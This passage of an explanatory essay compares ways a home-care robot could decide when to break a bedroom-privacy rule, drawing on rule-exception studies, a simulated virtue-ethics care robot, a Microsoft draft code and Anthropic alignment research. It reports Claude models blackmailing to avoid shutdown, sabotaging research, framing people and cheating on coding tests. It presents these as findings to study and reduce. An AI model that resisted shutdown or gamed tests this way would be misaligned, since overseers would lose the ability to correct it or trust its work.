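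Awad and colleagues turned these results into a model with three layers. The first holds the facts of the situation, such as the place and the reason for skipping. The second holds estimates of the effects on each person and of what would happen if everybody did it. The third is a table that converts the facts and estimates into a yes or no. When a situation is simple enough, the model can go straight from the facts to the answer.

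The home-care robot would replace its single concern value with several named estimates: how badly off the woman would be if it stayed out, how much she would mind if it came in, and what would happen if every care robot entered a bedroom after every thud. For the last estimate, if nine thuds in ten are dropped objects, robots that always went in would intrude nine times for each person they helped.

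The queue results themselves don't apply to the bedroom case. An exception in a queue helps one person and makes others wait longer, whereas an exception to the bedroom rule would both help the woman and intrude on her. A closer match is the paper's example of taking some coffee from a colleague's desk because the colleague would surely agree. The bedroom rule exists to protect the woman, so the designer can ask her, on an ordinary day, which exceptions she would accept.

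The table is the weak point, because it needs an answer for every combination of facts and estimates. Suppose a designer sorts each of the six estimates that affected approval into just four bands and distinguishes three locations. That makes 4⁶ × 3 = 12,288 combinations, while the study collected at most about 3,600 judgements, so the designer would have to guess most of the answers. Near ties are also a problem, because if 51% of people would enter after a thud and one unanswered call, a slightly different group might have voted to stay out.

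Awad and colleagues describe their work as a study of what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. They also did not test how well the finished model predicts judgements of new stories. The model's main attraction is that a carer could look at its separate estimates and find the wrong one. The carer might discover, for instance, that the robot had greatly underestimated how much the woman minds an intrusion.

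### A care robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a simulated care robot capable of pro-social rule bending, which means breaking a rule for someone else's benefit. In the simulation, a resident puts off a reminder to take her medicine, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. A rule requires the robot to report this to a care worker. The robot could instead respect her choice and just record it, or remind her again.

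The robot first finds the three most similar cases in a collection that an experienced care practitioner has judged. It then compares the practitioner's judgments in those cases with its "character", which consists of three settings: the weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, the weight it gives to her wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. It breaks a rule only if those judgments support doing so and the action passes every character check.

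The design has no affect variable, but it does have thresholds. If the expert advice favours wellbeing, the action must still reach a minimum score for autonomy:

minimum score = (autonomy setting − 10) ÷ 10

Disobeying the resident scores −0.7 for autonomy. Suppose a designer used the same check at the bedroom door, and the expert cases advised going in for the woman's wellbeing. With an autonomy setting of 2, the minimum allowed score is −0.8, so the robot may go in if doing so passes the other checks. With a setting of 4, the minimum is −0.6, so the robot stays out however badly she is hurt. A care home that raised the setting to show residents more respect might not expect this result.

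Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six cases, which varied in how much the medicine mattered and whether the resident had already missed two doses. The four behaved differently when less was at stake, but all of them alerted the care worker when the medicine was vital, such as insulin, and when the resident had missed two doses of a moderately important one, such as blood-pressure tablets.

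Two ethicists then rated each robot in each case from 1 to 5, and only one of their 48 ratings was below 3. But they took each robot's assigned character into account, so a high rating partly means that the robot acted in character. One ethicist gave two robots a 3 for following the expert advice, because their characters should have led them to put the resident's autonomy first.

The only low rating went to a robot with moderate settings whose resident had missed two doses of an unimportant medicine. The robot kept reminding her because it had ruled out recording the missed dose as too harmful to her wellbeing and reporting it as too great a loss of her autonomy. A robot that ruled out both entering the bedroom and messaging the carer might similarly stay in the hall and keep calling the woman's name.

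The case collection can also give bad advice. Each case gets a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the present situation, so closer cases count more. An exact match would mean dividing by zero, so any case within a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of 10. Suppose one stored case matches the robot's situation exactly and advises going in, while the next two are at a distance of 0.15 and advise staying out. Those two get a weight of about 6.7 each, or 13.3 together, and outweigh the exact match. The robot also uses its three nearest cases even if none is similar, so the first time smoke comes from under the bedroom door, it might follow advice from cases about dropped books.

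This design's main strength is that people can inspect its decisions. The log shows which cases each decision was based on and how close they were to the current situation, and the robot's explanation lists the rules the robot broke and whether experts supported the action. A carer who finds a bad judgement can correct that case or add one about smoke. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that the simulation is deliberately simple and not ready for a real home.

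### Asking a person, or failing the task

A robot could also leave every exception to people. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which should guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

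This is a good rule for tasks that can safely fail. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given coding tests that no honest solution could pass, it sometimes cheated. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would instead report that it couldn't do the work, and its user would lose little more than time.

A robot following this rule would stay in the hall outside the bedroom and tell the carer that it couldn't check on the woman, which could leave her on the floor. The carer's decision replaces the affect variable, so the design depends on the carer being available. The designer must decide in advance what the robot does if the carer doesn't answer. Staying in the hall keeps the woman waiting, but if the robot enters by default, the nephew can get it into her bedroom by blocking its connection to the carer.

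A chain of contacts would help. The robot could call a second carer after two minutes and an ambulance after five, all without breaking the bedroom rule. The woman could also decide in advance that the robot may enter if she doesn't answer within two minutes. It would then have her permission and wouldn't need to make an exception.

Asking too often is also a problem. Suppose one carer is responsible for 40 homes, and each robot reports three unexplained thuds a week. She receives 120 messages a week, or about 17 a day. After a month in which the thuds turn out to be dropped books, she may approve every request without listening to the recording. To send fewer messages, the robot needs a way to judge which thuds matter, so the designer again has to choose a threshold.

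A strict reading of the rule could make a robot less helpful. Asking a neighbour to knock on the bedroom door is probably a permitted alternative, while sending in the robot vacuum cleaner with a camera looks like a way around the rule. The designer has to explain how the two differ. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, harm increased when agents could no longer ask for clarification or propose something safer, so a robot that only refuses may do worse than one that also suggests a next step.

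An overseer can see when the robot asked, who answered and what they decided, which makes it much clearer who is responsible than a concern value does. But a record of requests leaves out every thud that the robot wrongly dismissed, so someone should also check a sample of the events it didn't report. There is no evidence yet of how well models would follow Microsoft's draft, because the company had not used it in training at the time of publication.

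### Judgement trained with written reasons

A designer can also train a model to understand what rules are for, in the hope that it will recognise an exception nobody listed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the misbehaviour arose largely because most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests had the model acting on its own with tools.

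Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 15% |
| The AI behaves well in such dilemmas and explains its values | about 3% |
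| A larger set of the explained examples | about 1% |
| The AI advises people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the tests and contained only about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger explained set. They also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. To prepare them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, so advice without careful reasons did little good.

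Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of these documents and stories, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The home-care robot's designer would replace the concern value with written reasons, explaining why privacy matters so much to someone who depends on others for care and when that person would want an exception. The training examples might show an AI advising a neighbour who has heard a fall next door. If the robot could apply what it learned to new situations, it could respond sensibly to water running out from under the bedroom door, which no appraisal rule or ranked list had covered.

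Behaviour learned in alignment training may not carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

When Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on dilemmas like the tests, scores on the tests improved but results on separate audits did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Similarly, a designer who trained the robot on hundreds of bedroom-door scenarios might get excellent results in those scenarios but learn little about what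 it would do at the bathroom door.

The newer methods improved behaviour in tests unlike their training examples, so Lindsey's remark limits how far we should trust them but doesn't refute them. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover. A robot moving through a real house differs more from text conversations than any of those tests do.

In a test with the original Claude Sonnet 4, the model misbehaved significantly more often even when the only change was that the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model then behaved more like the AI characters in the fiction it had learned from. A manufacturer that sold the home-care robot under a different name would need to repeat the safety tests with that name.

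An overseer can read the constitution, the training examples and the robot's explanation of what it did, but can't tell from them which consideration led to the decision. There is also no threshold or stored case to look up. The explanation is especially hard to judge because Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on well-argued explanations, so it may produce a well-argued one whatever caused its decision.

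A carer can test the robot's explanation by changing one fact at a time. If the robot says it stayed out to protect the woman's privacy, the carer can replay the same thud after the woman has given the robot permission to enter. If the robot still stays in the hall, privacy was not the whole reason.
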